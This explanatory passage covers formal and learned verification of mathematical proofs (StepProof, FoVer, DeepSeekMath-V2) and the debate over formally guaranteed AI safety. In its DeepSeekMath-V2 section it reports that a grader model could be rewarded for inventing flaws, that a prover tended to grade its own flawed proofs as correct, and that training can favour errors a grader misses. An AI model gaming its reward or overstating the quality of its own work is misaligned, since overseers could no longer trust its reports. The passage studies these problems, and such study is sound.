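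*StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) checks a written proof sentence by sentence in Isabelle. The program keeps the formal version of each sentence that passes and uses it as context for the next one. If a sentence fails, the user can try again, rewrite it, or put it on hold and continue as if it were true, much like using `sorry` in Lean. The user learns which sentence caused the problem, which is hard to tell when a program translates the whole proof at once.

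### What a failed proof means

When Lean rejects a tactic, the tactic failed on that goal, but when a prover fails on a translated step, the step or the translation may be wrong, or the prover may be too weak. Suppose, for example, that 900 of 1,000 steps are right and 80% of the translations are faithful. Suppose also that the prover proves 90% of the faithful translations that are true, and half of the unfaithful translations, whether or not the original step was right.

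| Step and translation | Proved | Not proved |
|---|---|---|
| Right step, faithful translation | 648 | 72 |
| Right step, unfaithful translation | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong step, faithful translation | 0 | 80 |
| Wrong step, unfaithful translation | 10 | 10 |

Of the 252 steps that the prover fails on, only 90 are wrong, so nearly two out of three failures are false alarms. A proof is much more reliable evidence than a failure, since only 10 of the 748 proved steps (1.3%) are wrong, compared with 10% of all steps.

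False alarms can be common. Hu and colleagues ran StepProof on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. These solutions are supposed to be correct, so nearly every failure should be a false alarm. Even with up to ten retries at each failed step, only 27.9% of the solutions passed completely, and in 50.5% no step passed. The translator was an 8-billion-parameter model and Isabelle had only its basic library, so a current system should do much better.

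How people write a solution also affects whether it passes. When Hu and colleagues slightly edited 100 number theory solutions to fit the sentence-by-sentence format, the share that passed completely rose from 6% to 12%.

In Liu and colleagues' data, 56.7% of the proved steps came from solutions with the right final answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps the prover failed on. The difference is modest, but it understates the quality of the labels, because a solution can contain many correct steps and still end in a wrong answer.

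Retrying the translation reduces false alarms but lets more errors through. In the table above, a wrong step has a 10% chance of passing. If the program makes ten independent translations and accepts the step when it can prove any of them, the chance rises to 65%. Searching for a disproof is safer, because a disproof rules out a weak prover as the cause of the failed proof, but it doesn't show whether the step or the translation was wrong.

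### How faithful the translations are

Liu and colleagues' translator produced valid Lean for 30,809 of 43,652 steps, or 70.6%, slightly less than the 72.2% they report. GPT-4o-mini rated 80.9% of the valid translations as matching the original step well. If that rate is right and the errors are independent, all the translations in a ten-step solution are faithful only 12% of the time. The evidence for the formal check also depends partly on the language model's informal ratings.

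Lean experts judged 60% of AlphaProof's translations of 50 IMO problems to be correct, and 64% of its translations of 50 Putnam problems. Hubert and colleagues had already filtered the candidates by majority vote, syntax checks and quick attempts at a proof or disproof. On the IMO problems, the translator did almost as well in number theory (77%) as in algebra, so combinatorics accounts for much of the shortfall. AlphaProof could still train on a wrong translation, but a proof of a different claim doesn't help someone check a particular argument.

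Research mathematics is harder to translate. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) describes a training set built from places where Lean projects depart from the papers they formalize, for instance by changing a definition or strengthening a hypothesis. On 645 tasks from projects the model had not seen, training raised the share of its statements that agreed with the project's version from 30% to 39%, though a statement that disagrees isn't always wrong.

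A translated proof can also differ from the original argument even when the theorem is right. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) describes a method in which a model rewrites the informal proof before translating it, and replaces the proof entirely if it isn't rigorous. For some number theory problems, the prompt includes advice to ignore the written argument and try all the cases in a range. This is sensible for a system meant to prove theorems, but if the formal proof goes through every case instead of following a pupil's argument, Lean's acceptance doesn't show whether that argument has a hole.

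*LeanSide* (2026) treats checking informal reasoning as a question of whether the formal proof preserves the content and organization of the informal one. In its approach, students revise their written proof and the formal version changes alongside it. People who can read the formal version of their own proof are well placed to notice if the translation has changed its meaning.

### Training a step checker on formal labels

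A model trained on formal labels can also read English directly, without translation when in use. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this method FoVer in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*. A PRM, or process reward model, scores single steps.

Language models first write step-by-step solutions to formal problems, and a program labels every step as correct or incorrect. Half of the data consists of logic puzzles that Z3, an automatic solver, checks. Suppose the premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and A, and a model offers this proof of C:

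- Step 1: from "A implies B" and A, conclude B.
- Step 2: from B and "A implies B", conclude C.

For each step, Z3 looks for a case in which everything the step cites is true but its conclusion is false. It finds none for the first step. For the second, it finds one in which A and B are true and C is false, so the label is "incorrect". C does follow from the premises, but the step cites the wrong one. Isabelle checks the other half of the data, which consists of formal proofs about school word problems.

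The training set has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Kamoi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to read a solution and output "correct" or "incorrect" for each step. They then tested the models on two tasks in ordinary text. In the first, the models spotted wrong steps that people had marked in mathematical solutions. The score is the chance that a model rates a random correct step above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. In the second, the models chose the best of seven solutions, and the score is the share of problems where the chosen solution was correct.

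| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting wrong steps in mathematics | 67.4 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 85.8 |
| Best of seven, mathematics | 53.0 | 54.7 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Best of seven, logic in English | 48.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Best of seven, whether one sentence implies another | 47.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Best of seven, three types of puzzle | 74.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 70.7 |
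| Best of seven, exam questions without mathematics | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |

The ten-point gain in spotting wrong steps is good evidence that the training transfers from formal symbols to English. The effect on final answers is much smaller in mathematics, partly because a checker can only choose among the seven solutions it is given. In one puzzle, a wrong step was that a woman could have visited an art show at a time when she was at the office. The trained Llama checker rated this step 0.06, while the untrained model rated it 0.94.

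The "before" columns are a weak baseline, since they show the same models without any training as checkers. Kamoi and colleagues also compared FoVer with existing step checkers trained on human labels or on repeated sampling of continuations. FoVer's Llama version did better than the two checkers it was compared with on implication and on the puzzles, but worse than both on the exam questions. However, those two had trained mainly on mathematics, which this comparison leaves out. FoVer's clearest advantage is that its labels need only one model call per solution, while the sampling method needs eight per step.

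Stronger models may gain less. With the newer Qwen 3 4B, training raised the average over five tests only from 86.5% to 87.2%, and the GSM8K score fell. Training can also make a checker too strict. In one solution, a step rounded 5.444… to 5.44 without harming the answer, but the model's score for that step dropped from 1.00 to 0.68 after training. Z3 and Isabelle don't distinguish harmless approximations from errors, so the model couldn't learn to do so from the training data.

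Checking reasoning is also different from producing it, and there is less evidence that training on formal proofs makes a model reason better in English. Kamoi and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Morishita and others in which a model trained directly on formal logic solutions improved little on general reasoning. Better results required translating the solutions into English and using a training method that limits forgetting. Kamoi and colleagues suggest that a checker avoids the problem because it outputs the same single word whether the reasoning is formal or in English, whereas a model that learns to write formal proofs may start to write differently on other tasks too.

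### Replacing the proof assistant with a learned grader

The third approach uses no formal checks. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs written in ordinary language. The model lists the flaws it finds and gives the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally wrong. Experts graded an initial set of proofs, and the model earned more reward the closer its score was to theirs.

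Under this reward, a grader that gave a bad proof the right score could invent the flaws and still get full marks. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. Adding its judgement to the reward raised the average quality score of the grader's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, though the meta-verifier itself gave those scores.

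The grader then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model also had to grade its own work, and its reward was

R = 0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-grade) × (quality of the self-analysis)

The accuracy is 1 minus the difference between the two grades. If the self-analysis gets full marks for quality, the rewards are:

| Grader's score | Self-grade 1 | Self-grade 0.5 | Self-grade 0 |
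|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A model that has failed to find a proof therefore does best to report the failure. Before this training, the model tended to label its own proofs correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws.

As the proofs improved, people took longer to find errors, so Shao and colleagues automated the grading of new training examples. The grader examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any flaws it reported. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders completely. The researchers report that in spot checks, the automated grades agreed well with expert judgement.

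For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and graded each one 64 times. It then used the criticisms to revise the best proofs, stopping when one passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Experts who assessed the final proofs judged that it solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025, enough for a gold medal. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, where the best human score was 90. The problems were already public, so this was a weaker test than taking part in the competitions.

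Google DeepMind's Deep Think model had already reached the gold-medal standard at IMO 2025 itself. According to Shao and colleagues, it worked purely in natural language, so a model evidently doesn't need formal step checks to write strong proofs. A year earlier the company had used AlphaProof. In Wieser's (2025) Lean Zulip thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a user asked whether the change meant that AlphaProof's approach was falling behind general models, and nobody replied. The other results from IMO 2025 don't suggest that it was, since Aristotle and Seed-Prover, which both use Lean, reached the same medal level.

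A learned grader gives less assurance that a proof is right than Lean's kernel, which applies the same rules however persuasive the proof is. In Shao and colleagues' search, one model writes the proofs and does all the grading. If it treats a false lemma as true, it may use the lemma in the proof and accept it in every check, and then 64 passes are little better evidence than one. If the checks were independent, a flaw that each had a 90% chance of missing would survive all 64 only about 0.1% of the time. The training also rewards proofs that the grader accepts, so it can favour errors that the grader tends to miss.

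At competition level, experts can make up for this by reading the final proofs, which are short, but they couldn't read an argument that ran to hundreds of thousands of pages. If such a proof were written in Lean, several independently written kernels could check it. Approval from a set of learned graders would be much weaker evidence that it was correct, especially if the graders had learned from similar data and missed the same kinds of errors.

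### The dispute over guarantees for AI systems

Some researchers want formal assurance for AI systems' behaviour as well as their mathematics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

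Dalrymple and colleagues point out that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and that AI systems may soon be at least as critical. They argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to show that a system is safe, with evidence strong enough to justify high confidence. They also think research could plausibly make such guarantees practical while keeping the systems competitive.

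The proposal would, in effect, create the four conditions for plans of action. The specification fixes the claim in advance, and the world model computes what each step leads to, as Lean does for a tactic. Someone overseeing the AI system would then need to understand only the specification and the world model, not the system's reasoning.

Critics object that this leaves the hard part to people. For an AI system that controls the cooling of a chemical plant, engineers can specify that the temperature must stay below 90 °C, and they have good equations for how heat spreads. Even with a proof based on these, the temperature can still exceed the limit if a valve sticks and the model doesn't include sticking valves. For an AI system that gives advice or runs a company's computers, there are no comparable equations, and nobody has a formal definition of harm to put in the specification.

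A simple bound shows how much depends on the model:

chance of harm ≤ chance of harm if the model is right + chance that the model is wrong

If the proof limits the first term to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the bound for the real system is about 1%. Better proofs can't reduce the chance of such an omission.

Defenders of formal guarantees can answer that every safety argument depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal argument at least states its assumptions so that others can challenge them. They can also begin with narrow properties, such as a program never sending data to an address outside an approved list. Such a property is useful for oversight, though it falls far short of "causes no harm". It also mostly concerns software, whose behaviour engineers can describe exactly.

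Since 2024 the argument has shifted towards the critics' main point. Proofs have become far easier to produce, so the difficulty of producing them is a weaker objection than it was. Writing the right specification has not become easier to the same degree, even for small programs. Most of the verified Dafny programs that Silva and colleagues examined had specifications that also permitted other outputs. Formal guarantees look most promising where people can state the property in a few lines and know the system well enough to model it. Outside those areas, a correct proof can still provide little evidence about whether the AI system is safe.
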